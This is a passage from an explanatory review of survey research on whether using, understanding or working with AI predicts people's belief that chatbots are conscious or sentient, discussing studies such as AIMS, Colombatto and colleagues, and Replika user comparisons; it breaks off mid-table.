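# Does familiarity with AI predict belief that AI is sentient?

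## The question, the terms and the measures

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people hold a conversation with one. Some people who talk with these systems come to think that the systems have feelings or some kind of inner life. Psychologists and survey researchers have tried to measure how common such beliefs are and who holds them. People who are familiar with AI, because they use it a lot, know how it works or build it for a living, might be more or less likely than others to think it is conscious.

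In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and he lost his job over it (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) presents the case as a sign that even people with technical expertise can mistake fluent talk about emotions for consciousness. That seems right, but a single case cannot establish a tendency in either direction. Google and the scientific community also had expertise, and they rejected Lemoine's claim.

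Why Lemoine believed what he did is a separate question from whether he was correct. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) distinguishes the ontological question of whether a system has experience at all from the attributional question of whether, and on what basis, people ascribe consciousness to it. The question about familiarity concerns attributions, which are people's judgements, right or wrong, that a system has some mental state.

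### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that harming it wrongs it. A vase has no moral status, so someone who smashes it may wrong its owner but does not wrong the vase.

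Many people treat sentience as the main basis for moral status, though it is not the only possible one. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, lists interests, autonomy and rationality among the alternatives. He adds that people might come to see AIs as sentient and still grant them little or no moral consideration, as many people do with animals.

Belief that sentient AI exists is also distinct from concern for AI that might be sentient. Anthis and colleagues measure both in the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which uses nationally representative samples of US adults. In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, while 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. Many respondents must therefore have agreed with the second statement without asserting the first. The two positions are consistent, since a person can think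 it would be wrong to torture a sentient machine without believing that any exist.

The word "sentient" affected the answers. Later in 2023, Anthis and colleagues put the same statements to another sample without that word. Agreement that it is wrong to physically damage AIs without their consent was 65.1% for sentient AIs and 46.2% for AIs in general. For legal rights, the figures were 37.7% and 26.8%. Support for campaigns against exploitation barely differed, at 55.8% and 53.0%. Part of the gap may come from the surrounding questions, since the later questionnaire focused more on the risks of AI. The definition of "robots/AIs" also included systems that may exist in the future, so even the answers about AIs in general are not only about the chatbots of 2023.

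Familiarity could easily change one of these outcomes without changing the other. A user who grows fond of a chatbot might want people to treat it kindly without believing that it feels anything. A programmer might be sure that no current AI system is sentient but take the prospect of a sentient one more seriously than most people do.

### Three kinds of familiarity

Use frequency is how often a person says they use an AI system. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked separately about three types of application: digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and social applications such as Replika and Character AI. The social applications are companion chatbots, designed for social or emotional conversation. Respondents chose among eight answers, from never having used them to using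 them more than once a day. Asking about each type separately is useful because two daily users can have very different kinds of contact with AI, for example if one asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas and the other says goodnight to a companion.

Technical knowledge is what a person knows about how AI systems work. It neither requires frequent use of AI nor necessarily results from it. Professional contact means working on or with AI in a job or in research. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 16.5% of respondents said they worked with AI or robotic devices, a broad category that presumably includes both warehouse workers and machine-learning engineers.

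Using AI often, understanding it technically and working with it professionally may well shift belief in different directions, because they give people different evidence. A frequent user mostly sees outward behaviour: fluent answers, apologies, expressions of interest. Someone with technical knowledge also knows something about how the system produces that behaviour. Since a system's behaviour may be a poor match for its internal workings, Caviola asks whether lay and expert judgements will diverge. He leaves the question open and allows that any gap could go either way, since a system that doesn't seem human at all might have internal workings that persuade experts. People who work with AI professionally get some of both kinds of evidence, but they also have a stake in the answer. Caviola notes that developers would have an incentive not to recognise AI sentience if doing so were very costly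 economically.

The three also tend to occur in the same people. An AI engineer probably uses chatbots daily, knows how they work and earns a salary from them, so a researcher who measures only use will pick up some of the effects of the other two.

### Four ways to measure belief

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 (clearly lacks conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). Colombatto and Fleming had used the same scale a year earlier. The 100-point scale lets researchers detect small shifts in opinion, but ratings between the two ends are harder to interpret. The labels suggest degrees of confidence, so a rating of 30 would mean "probably not conscious". A respondent could just as well read the scale as an amount and use 30 to mean "somewhat conscious".

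The AIMS question is blunter. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience on the page, then asked whether any robots or AIs that existed in 2023 were sentient, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as the choices. The definition makes the word less ambiguous, but the question covers any existing AI, and answers differ when researchers name a particular one. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, note that in the AIMS data 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, while 20% believed at least some existing AI was.

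The answer options also affect the results. When AIMS respondents could say "not sure", 23.8% said that AI could never be sentient. Only 10.0% chose "never" when they had to guess how many years away sentient AI was, with no "not sure" option.

A third approach breaks the mind into parts. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, or with a single personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers then applied factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, and the 18 capacities fell into two groups:

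- Experience, the capacity to feel, took in 11 capacities, among them hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. It accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings.
- Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, took in seven, among them self-control, memory, planning and thought. It accounted for 8%.

Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. They were more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher on experience, and more likely to think a character deserved punishment if they rated it higher on agency. Experience ratings are therefore the more relevant measure of beliefs about sentience and moral status, since a high agency rating may only mean that the respondent finds an AI system clever.

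Later researchers have applied the scheme to chatbots. Their results agree on which dimension people rate higher, but not on how high the ratings are. In the 2024 sample, ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 for ten abilities such as reasoning and memory (a dimension Colombatto and colleagues call "intelligence") and 12 for ten states such as happiness and fear. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US residents rate a range of AIs alongside other things, including rocks, ants and adult humans. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. Yet AIMS respondents in 2023 gave large language models an average of 32 out of 100 for "having feelings". The gap could be due to the comparisons in the Ladak study, which may have lowered participants' ratings of AI, or to the studies' use of different survey panels.

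The remaining instrument measures the respondent's anthropomorphic tendency, a general readiness to see human qualities in animals, machines and natural things. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced this questionnaire in *Who Sees Human?*. It has 15 items rated from 0 to 10, such as how far the average robot has consciousness. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* describes a further 15 items as a control. These concern qualities unrelated to minds, such as how lethargic the average camera is, and help to identify people who give high ratings to everything. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley found that people's scores were related to how much moral care they extend to an agent and how much they trust it.

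Some of the questionnaire's items are about robots and computers, so a correlation between the total score and belief in AI consciousness comes partly from asking nearly the same question twice. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* also notes that respondents must think abstractly about whether objects have minds. Someone who often gets angry at a printer could therefore still answer zero to every item.

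### "Some possibility" and "yes"

The 2024 survey's results can be summarized in very different ways. Of the 410 respondents, 57% rated ChatGPT above the lowest point of the scale, so a newspaper could defend the headline "Most Americans think ChatGPT might be conscious," though that is a generous reading. But the median rating was 6 on a scale that runs to 100, so the same responses could also support "The typical American is nearly certain that ChatGPT is not conscious." The mean was as high as 21.5 only because a minority gave much higher ratings.

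Researchers also sometimes treat attributing some consciousness to AI as attributing a high degree of it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* claims that language models elicit "high attributions of consciousness", citing a finding that most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to them. That majority includes anyone who answered above the minimum, which can be far below high.

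In the 2023 AIMS survey, 18.8% said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. These answers could be reported as one in five Americans believing in sentient AI, or as fewer than half denying it. The "yes" and "not sure" answers add up to 57.8%, almost exactly the share that rated ChatGPT above 1, the lowest point on the scale, a year later. The match may be luck, because the two surveys differ in the term used, the AI asked about, the year and the panel. Still, it suggests that a rating above 1 is closer to "I wouldn't rule it out" than to "yes".

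If familiarity through daily use moves people from 1 to 5 on the scale, the share above the lowest point will rise, but the share who would say "yes" may not change.

### Why contact might raise belief, and why it might lower it

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors determine when people anthropomorphise, or see human characteristics, intentions or emotions in something that is not human. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is what people know about being human, which they apply when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and understand what another agent does. The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for social contact.

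All three give reason to expect belief to rise with familiarity. A chatbot speaks in the first person and responds to what the user tells it, so each session brings to mind what the user knows about people. Its answers vary, and thinking of it as someone with moods and aims helps the user make sense of them. A user who wants company has a further reason to see it as a companion.

The same factors also give reason to expect anthropomorphism to fall with use. With practice, users learn that the particular system they use invents references, loses track of the conversation and agrees with whatever they said last. That knowledge competes with their knowledge of humans as a basis for understanding the system. Once users can predict the system's behaviour, they also have less need to explain it by attributing a mind to the system. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues,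 2010) offers some support for this last point. In five studies, people anthropomorphised more when the researchers raised their effectance motivation, for example by making an agent less predictable. The converse would be that predictability lowers anthropomorphism. But heavy use may not make a chatbot predictable, because it can give different answers to the same question.

A theory that can accommodate both a rise and a fall predicts little unless it is applied to one kind of familiarity at a time. Use of companion chatbots should go with more attribution, since it engages the social motive most strongly. Technical knowledge should go with less, because it provides a rival explanation, though perhaps an incomplete one, since Anthis and colleagues point out that even experts often can't readily explain what deep learning systems do. For everyday use of a general chatbot, the influences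 could cancel out, or they could operate at different times, with the first conversations raising attribution and the following months lowering it.

The theory also covers all kinds of human qualities. If regular users rated ChatGPT's planning ability higher than other people did, that would fit the theory but give us almost no evidence about belief in sentience.

### What a correlation and a regression coefficient mean

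Much of the evidence on these predictions comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which researchers measure everything at one time. They usually report the result as a correlation or a regression coefficient.

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 or −1 a person's position on one measure exactly predicts their position on the other. *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (2026), a study of robot pets, reports a correlation of *r* = 0.21 between anthropomorphic tendency and openness to robots as companions. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 4%. A large sample can reveal a relationship this weak, but it would be a poor guide to any one person's openness.

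A regression coefficient gives the average difference in the outcome, in the outcome's own units, between people who are one step apart on one predictor and equal on the other predictors in the analysis. When Colombatto and colleagues related consciousness ratings to the three kinds of use, the coefficient for companion chatbots was 4.5. If two groups use digital assistants and general chatbots equally often but are one step apart on the eight-step scale for companion chatbots, the more frequent companion users would rate ChatGPT about 4.5 points higher out of 100, on average. The calculation treats every step as equal, so going from monthly to fortnightly use counts as much as going from weekly to daily.

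Researchers normally attach a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For that coefficient, the interval was 3.2 to 5.8. When an interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. On the AIMS question about exploitation campaigns, for example, the difference between sentient AIs and AIs in general was 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 7.3. This does not establish that there is no difference. Some researchers compute a Bayes factor to weigh the evidence for "no relationship" directly. It measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Colombatto and colleagues set thresholds of 3 and 0.3 in advance and treated values between them as inconclusive.

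A correlation or regression coefficient from a single survey cannot establish what causes what. Using companion chatbots may lead people to see minds in AI, or people who already see minds in AI may be more likely to download the chatbots.

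## Surveys that compare chatbot use with belief in AI consciousness

### A correlation that ran against the prediction

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US residents in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample roughly matched the US population in age and gender. Participants rated ChatGPT on the same 100-point consciousness scale as the 2024 sample. The mean rating was 25.6, and a third of participants chose the lowest point. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to attribute to ChatGPT other mental states associated with subjective experience, so the single question seems to have measured more than noise.

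Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. They had expected the opposite because, as Colombatto explained in *Tool or conscious entity?* (2024), an article in the University of Waterloo newspaper Imprint, "if you use it frequently, you kind of see it as a tool". She said that she and Fleming did not know whether use led to belief or belief to use.

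The result contradicted the researchers' own prediction, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for it. But a positive correlation doesn't show how much higher daily users rate ChatGPT than non-users do. The gap could be two points or thirty. A two-point gap would matter little, but a thirty-point gap would suggest that public opinion could look very different once most people use chatbots every day.

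Retellings have made the finding sound broader than it is. Live Science ran the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, but Colombatto and Fleming sampled US residents, whether or not they used ChatGPT. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, apparently citing the same survey, refers to higher attributions among people "more familiar with AI systems". Colombatto herself spoke of familiarity and frequent use together in the interview. A reader who sees only the word "familiar" could easily conclude that people who understand AI better are more inclined to think it conscious, but a question about frequency of use cannot show that.

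### Use of companion chatbots, general chatbots and digital assistants

A year later, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US participants how often they used each type of application and coded the answers from 0 for "never" to 7 for "more than once a day". Participants used digital assistants the most, with a median of about once a day, compared with about once a week for general chatbots. At least half had never used a companion chatbot.

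The researchers then entered all three kinds of use into one regression to predict consciousness ratings. The table below gives the coefficient for each, along with that coefficient multiplied by seven, which is the predicted difference in rating between someone who has never used a type of application and someone who uses it more than once a day.

| Kind of use | Points per step (95% interval) | Points over seven steps (95% interval) |
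|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 4.50 (3.24 to 5.76) | 31.5 (22.7 to 40.3) |
| General chatbots | 0.30 (−1.01 to 1.60) | 2.1 (−7.1 to 11.2) |
| Digital assistants | −0.02 (−1.27 to 1.24) | −0.1 (−8.9 to 8.7) |

The 31.5-point difference for companion chatbots is larger than the average rating in the whole sample, which was 21.5. But companion chatbot use accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other two kinds of use leave unexplained, so most of the disagreement about whether ChatGPT is conscious has to do with other factors.

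For general chatbots, the best estimate is a difference of about two points between the heaviest users and people who have never tried one, but the interval includes a difference of eleven points, which would be large enough to matter. The Bayesian analysis gives a clearer answer. Colombatto and colleagues first gave each kind of use a 50% chance of belonging in the model. After they took the data into account, the chance fell to 14% for general chatbots and 13% for digital assistants, and rose to almost 100% for companion chatbots. The Bayes factor for general chatbots was 0.16, meaning the data were about six times as likely if general chatbot use was left out of the model. This is moderate evidence that there is no relationship.

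Multiplying by seven ignores that the steps represent very different amounts of use. Someone who goes from using an application about once a month to about once a fortnight adds around 14 occasions a year. Someone who goes from about once a week to about once a day adds more than 300. The lowest step, from "never" to "only tried these a couple of times", adds hardly any use, but it separates people curious enough to try the application from people who were not. The scale also ignores session length, so a two-hour conversation counts the same as a request for a recipe.

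The unequal steps matter most for companion chatbots because so many participants had never used one, and the slope depends heavily on how those people differ from everyone else. Suppose ratings were 15 points higher among people who had tried a companion chatbot than among people who had not, but no higher among daily users than among people who had tried one twice. A straight line fitted to those data would still slope upwards, wrongly suggesting that belief rises steadily with use. The average rating for each of the eight answers would help show whether belief does rise steadily.

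Careless answers could also have made the slope steeper. Most participants rarely or never used companion chatbots and gave ChatGPT a low consciousness rating. A participant who clicked at random would usually score much higher on both measures, and so would look like a companion chatbot user who thinks ChatGPT may be conscious. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed attention checks in another part of the study, which should have removed the worst cases, though perhaps not all of them.

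The analyses of use were exploratory, so the researchers had not committed to them before collecting the data. Researchers who try enough analyses will find something by luck. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the companion chatbot result, because the coefficient is seven times its standard error. It also doesn't seem to be a good explanation for the contrast with general chatbots, since the two intervals do not overlap. A new study, planned in advance to test the contrast directly, would still be useful.

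Companion chatbot users seem to have seen more feeling in ChatGPT without relying on it more for facts. In the same study, participants answered questions about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. With each step up in companion chatbot use, people took the advice about 2.3 percentage points less often.

### Did the 2024 survey fail to replicate the earlier one?

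ChatGPT is a general chatbot, so the obvious comparison for the positive correlation from July 2023 is the 2024 coefficient for general chatbots. The earlier result did not hold up on that comparison. The second sample was larger and used the same consciousness scale, but people who used general chatbots more often gave barely higher ratings.

There are two reasons to hesitate before calling this a failed replication. The first is that the 2024 interval is wide. It runs up to 1.6, so if the true relationship in 2023 was about one point per step, the interval would easily include it. The two surveys could then have had different results even though the underlying relationship was the same modest one.

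The more important reason is that the 2024 coefficient compares people who differ in general chatbot use but use companion chatbots equally often. A simple correlation between ChatGPT use and belief makes no such adjustment, so if people who use ChatGPT a lot also tend to use companion chatbots more, it will partly reflect the relationship between companion chatbot use and belief.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each step up in general chatbot use goes with 0.3 of a step more companion chatbot use. An analysis that ignored companion chatbots would then give a slope for general chatbots of about 0.30 + (4.50 × 0.3) = 1.65 points per step, or about 12 points over the whole scale. Given the spread of answers in the 2024 data, that would be a correlation of about 0.14, enough to be statistically significant in a survey of 300 people. The 2023 survey could therefore have found its positive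 correlation even if ChatGPT use had no relationship with belief apart from its overlap with companion chatbot use.

Other researchers could fairly easily check whether the real overlap is anywhere near 0.3, because Colombatto and Fleming have put their data and code online, and Colombatto and colleagues have done the same for the 2024 survey. They could calculate the unadjusted relationship between general chatbot use and consciousness ratings in 2024 and compare it with the 2023 figure. If the two were similar, the later survey would have refined the earlier result by showing where it came from. If the 2024 figure were close to zero even without the adjustment, it would be fairer to say that the earlier result failed to replicate.

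The mix of frequent users may also have changed between the surveys. People who used ChatGPT every day in July 2023 were early enthusiasts. A year later, daily users probably included more people who had started because their employer or college expected it. If enthusiasts are more open to the idea of machine consciousness, the correlation could have shrunk without anyone changing their mind.

Refinement seems the better guess because the companion chatbot result is strong and the two kinds of use probably overlap somewhat, but it remains a guess. The claim that people who use ChatGPT more are more likely to think it conscious should be qualified, though it seldom is, because the better of the two surveys found no such relationship once it took companion chatbots into account.

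### Replika users and non-users

*Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023), an earlier study with a very different design, also linked the use of companion chatbots to belief in AI consciousness. In January and February 2023, it compared 82 regular users of Replika with 135 non-users. Replika gives each user a chatbot with a voice and an animated body, which people use as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. The researchers found the users through a Reddit forum about Replika and the non-users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Non-users read a description of Replika, looked at pictures of it and imagined using it when they answered.

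Each participant answered several questions about the chatbot's mind on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers into separate scores:

- For consciousness, users averaged 4.00 and non-users 3.01.
- For experience, users averaged 3.60 and non-users 1.96.
- For agency, users averaged 3.61 and non-users 3.91, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap in consciousness ratings between users and non-users is about a sixth of the scale, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.54 points. The gap in experience ratings is over a quarter of the scale. Users did not rate Replika higher for agency, so they differed from non-users on whether it feels, rather than rating it higher on everything.

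The users' average score of 4.00 is the midpoint of the scale, so on average they were not convinced that Replika is conscious. Most of them may have been unsure, or there may have been roughly equal numbers of believers and disbelievers.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the 2024 survey in most respects. A forum about Replika is likely to attract its keenest users and unlikely to include people who tried it, found it hollow and deleted it. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users. Guingrich and Graziano compared the group averages without adjusting for such differences. Users were also judging a particular chatbot they had talked to for some time, while non-users had only a paragraph and some pictures to go on.

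Users were also more comfortable with the idea of a conscious chatbot. When asked how they would feel if their Replika developed real emotions, they averaged 5.46 on a scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", while non-users averaged 3.05. People who would like a companion with real emotions have a motive to download Replika, and perhaps also to believe that it already has them.

The non-users' answers give some support to the idea that belief can precede use. Among people who had never used Replika, those who thought it more conscious also expected a relationship with it to benefit their social lives and self-esteem more (*r* = 0.28). Those people would presumably be more likely to try it. If enough of them did, users would rate Replika as more conscious than non-users do, even if using it changed nobody's opinion. The correlation was stronger among users (*r* = 0.44), so use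 may also have an effect, but the two groups were recruited differently and the questions to non-users were hypothetical.

A better test would compare how much consciousness heavy and light users of Replika attribute to it, because both groups chose to use it. Guingrich and Graziano recorded how long people had used Replika and how intensively. Both measures correlated with slightly greater reported social benefits, each explaining less than a tenth of the variation. The survey data are public, so other researchers could check whether these measures also correlate with consciousness ratings.

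### Knowledge and use in a South Korean sample

Kang, Yun and colleagues (*Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, 2025) measured technical knowledge as well as use. They recruited 123 adults from what they describe as the general population of South Korea. The sample was not typical of that population, since more than nine in ten participants had a university degree and 70% were under 40. Most had used a chatbot based on a large language model, and a fifth used one daily or almost daily.

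To measure knowledge, the researchers asked six questions about how language models are trained, how they operate and how to use them. Each was scored from 0 to 3, and the average total was 7.8 out of 18. The four-point scale suggests that participants rated their own knowledge rather than taking a test. If so, a high score could reflect confidence as much as understanding.

Participants then read 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus and rated how conscious it seemed in each. At the end, they rated the overall likelihood that it had subjective consciousness, from 1 to 5. Only 9% chose the lowest rating, and 46% chose 4 or 5.

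Kang and colleagues found that both kinds of familiarity correlated with higher ratings, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.34 for knowledge and 0.31 for frequency of use. Spearman's ρ compares people's rank order on two measures, so it doesn't assume that every step on a scale is equal.

These estimates are imprecise because there were only 123 participants. The rough 95% intervals are 0.17 to 0.49 for knowledge and 0.14 to 0.47 for use. So both relationships probably exist among people like these participants, but they could be weak or fairly strong. There is no evidence here that knowledge matters more than use.

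The two correlations also can't show whether knowledge and use are each related to belief independently of the other. People who know more about chatbots probably use them more. If knowledge and use were correlated at 0.5, adjusting each for the other would reduce the correlation with belief to about 0.22 for knowledge and about 0.17 for use. The correlation for use would then no longer be statistically significant in a sample of this size. Kang and colleagues also did not separate companion chatbots from general ones, so their result for use could hide the same mixture as the 2023 US survey.

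The result for knowledge is harder to reconcile with the prediction that technical knowledge makes people less likely to attribute consciousness to AI. The prediction may be wrong, but the average score of 7.8 out of 18 suggests that few participants were experts. People with a little knowledge might be impressed by what language models can do without having an explanation for it other than consciousness.

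The wording of the final question may matter too. Kang and colleagues describe it in one place as asking how likely it is that Claude 3 Opus has consciousness, and in another that AI *could* experience it. A well-informed person might think an AI could be conscious in principle but doubt that this one was, while someone who knew little about AI might rule out both. If participants took the question in the second sense, those who knew more could give higher ratings without believing that any existing system is conscious.

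Participants had also just spent a long time judging passages from the system they were rating, so their answers may reflect their reactions to those passages as much as their prior beliefs. Kang and colleagues suggest that familiarity may help produce belief, and that public perceptions could change as more people gain experience with language models. They could be right, but one survey of 123 people at a single time is very weak evidence for a forecast.

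### Why the type of chatbot might matter

Differences between the passages may help explain why companion chatbot use and general chatbot use might relate differently to belief in AI consciousness. Three of the researchers scored each passage on eight features, such as fluency, empathy and knowledge. Kang and colleagues then tested, for each participant separately, which features went with a higher consciousness rating. Together, the features predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 participants. Of those 82, 39 gave higher ratings to passages in which Claude reflected on itself, and 35 gave higher ratings to passages in which it expressed its own emotions. Passages that mainly displayed knowledge got lower ratings from 39. Empathy with the user's feelings made little difference.

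If these reactions are typical, what people talk about with a chatbot could matter more than how often they talk. Someone who asks a general chatbot practical questions all day will mostly see it display knowledge, and could have less reason to think that AI feels anything than someone who chats briefly with a companion chatbot.

General chatbots also tend to deny being conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) asked several current systems whether they were conscious, and many said no. Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that such answers very probably result from how companies train the models to respond, and that they are not evidence about consciousness in either direction. The denials could still influence users. ChatGPT often denies being conscious when asked, and frequent users have had more opportunities to ask.

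This explanation fits the 2024 results, but they do not test it, because Colombatto and colleagues asked how often people used each type of application, not what they used it for. Some people confide in ChatGPT, and others presumably use Character AI to pass the time with fictional characters they do not take seriously. A survey that recorded what people discussed with a chatbot, as well as how often they used it, could compare emotional and practical use of the same general chatbot. If the explanation is right, only emotional use should be associated with higher ratings.

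### Larger surveys that say less about use

*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, who answered on the same 100-point scale as the US samples. Of these, 74% rated ChatGPT above the lowest point. The paper highlights that older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and that people on the political right attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT.

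The Polish paper suggests that limited understanding of how language models work is one reason so many people attribute consciousness to them. The knowledge scores in South Korea would lead us to expect the opposite. The education result supports the paper's suggestion only weakly, because the association is small and a degree in history or law doesn't teach people how a language model produces text. But the South Korean result is no firmer, so the relationship between knowledge and belief among the general public is still unclear.

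The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* draws on surveys of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Of the respondents, 36.3% said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The organisation describes belief in AI consciousness as a personal conclusion that people tend to reach through experience. Believers described things an AI had done, such as changing its tone or asking unprompted questions, while sceptics tended to say a machine could not be conscious whatever it did.

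These answers show how people justify their views, but not whether people with more experience are more likely to believe that AI is conscious. A sceptic who argues from general principles may have used chatbots every day for two years. The 36.3% figure doesn't settle the matter either. Only people who have encountered an AI can have had such a feeling about one, so users would be more likely than non-users to say yes even if use had no influence on belief. The question also combines two different impressions. A person can feel that a chatbot understood their mood, in the sense that it responded aptly, without suspecting that it was conscious.

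Responses in this research also differed greatly between cultures. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93–100% of respondents agreed that AI will always be a "well-oiled machine" without consciousness, compared with 19–22% in Southern Europe. If chatbot use also varies between regions, a correlation between use and belief across the whole international sample could mostly reflect where people live. Testing whether use is related to belief would therefore require comparing heavier and lighter users within the same country.

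The following table lists the cross-sectional results that relate use or knowledge to attributions of consciousness.

| Study | Data collected | Sample | Kind of familiarity | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | January–February 2023 | 82 Replika users, 135 non-users | Regular Replika use against none | Consciousness and experience, 1–7 | Positive for both |
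| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | 300 US residents | Frequency of ChatGPT use | Consciousness, 1–100 | Positive |
| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | 410 US adults | Frequency of companion chatbot use | Consciousness, 1–100 | Positive (4.50 points per step) |
| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | Same 410 adults | Frequency of general chatbot use | Consciousness, 1–100 | None detected (0.30 points per step) |
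| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | Same 410 adults | Frequency of digital assistant use | Consciousness, 1–100 | None detected (−0.02 points per step) |
| Kang and colleagues | Published 2025 | 123 South Korean adults | Frequency of chatbot use | Likelihood of consciousness, 1–5 | Positive (ρ = 0.31) |
| Kang and colleagues | Published 2025 | Same 123 adults | Knowledge of language models | Likelihood of consciousness, 1–5 | Positive (ρ = 0.34) |

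## National surveys of moral concern for AI, and change as use has spread

Most researchers who surveyed chatbot users asked whether AI is conscious but not whether it matters morally. The AIMS survey of US adults covers both. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, first ran it a year before ChatGPT came out and has repeated it since, so the results show what happened to belief as chatbots went from a novelty to something most Americans use every week.

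### What AIMS counts as contact with AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) covers 1,232 people surveyed in November and December 2021. The Sentience Institute surveyed another 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 more between May and July 2023 for a supplement on AI safety, making 3,500 in all. It recruited a new sample each time and weighted the answers to match the census on characteristics such as age, education and income. The results can therefore show whether the US public's views changed, but not which people changed theirs.

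Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, list the questions about contact with AI:

- Ownership: whether respondents own "AI or robotic devices that can detect their environment and respond appropriately". In the main 2023 survey, 29.2% did.
- Work: whether they work with AI or robotic devices in their job.
- Interaction: how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and can choose their own behaviour.
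- Media: how often they read or watch anything about robots or AI, from films and news to product descriptions and journal papers.

None of these questions mentions chatbots. A robot vacuum cleaner counts as a device that detects its environment and responds, but someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes every evening may not think of it as a device that chooses its own behaviour.

AIMS probably misses a lot of chatbot use as a result. In a further wave from November and December 2024, only 29% of a nationally representative sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Yet Elon University polling found that in early 2025, 52% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week (described in Rainie and Anderson 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The samples differed, but the gap seems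 too large for that to explain all of it. Many people presumably don't think of typing a question into ChatGPT as having a conversation with an AI.

Another problem is that, for the 2023 supplement, the researchers averaged the interaction and media questions into an index called "exposure to AI narratives". Half of that index measures how often people interact with AI, which has nothing to do with narratives. If people who score higher on it show more moral concern, the reason could be the devices they use, the films they watch or both.

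### Ownership and exposure as predictors

Using the 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues tested which characteristics predicted six measures: mind perception, moral concern for particular kinds of AI, concern for how people treat sentient AI, support for protecting AI from malicious people, support for activism on behalf of sentient AI, and caution about developing it. Owning a device was not significantly associated with any of them. Exposure to AI narratives predicted five of the six, and seven of nine forecasts about the future of sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories and information may shape public opinion more than owning a device does.

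The researchers may be right, but device ownership is a weak test of the alternative, because someone can own a robot vacuum cleaner for years without having a reason to wonder whether it feels anything. If they built the 2021 exposure index the same way as the 2023 one, part of its association with moral concern could also come from AI use.

The six measures do not include the yes-or-no question of whether sentient AI already exists. The closest is mind perception, which averages ratings of current AI for emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality. Only the first two concern experience. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, respondents in 2021 gave current AI an average of 63 out of 100 for analytical thinking and 34 for feelings. People with more exposure to AI could score higher on the index just because they rate AI higher for analytical thinking.

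The Sentience Institute has published the AIMS data, so anyone can compare the share of "yes" answers among people who interact with AI every day with the share among people who never do. That comparison would give much more direct evidence about belief in current sentience than the index does.

### A more familiar sample with less belief

In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also asked 1,510 US adults on Prolific the AIMS questions, to see whether this cheaper source of participants would give the same results as their usual panels. The Prolific and panel samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

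| | National sample (1,099) | Prolific sample (1,510) |
|---|---|---|
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
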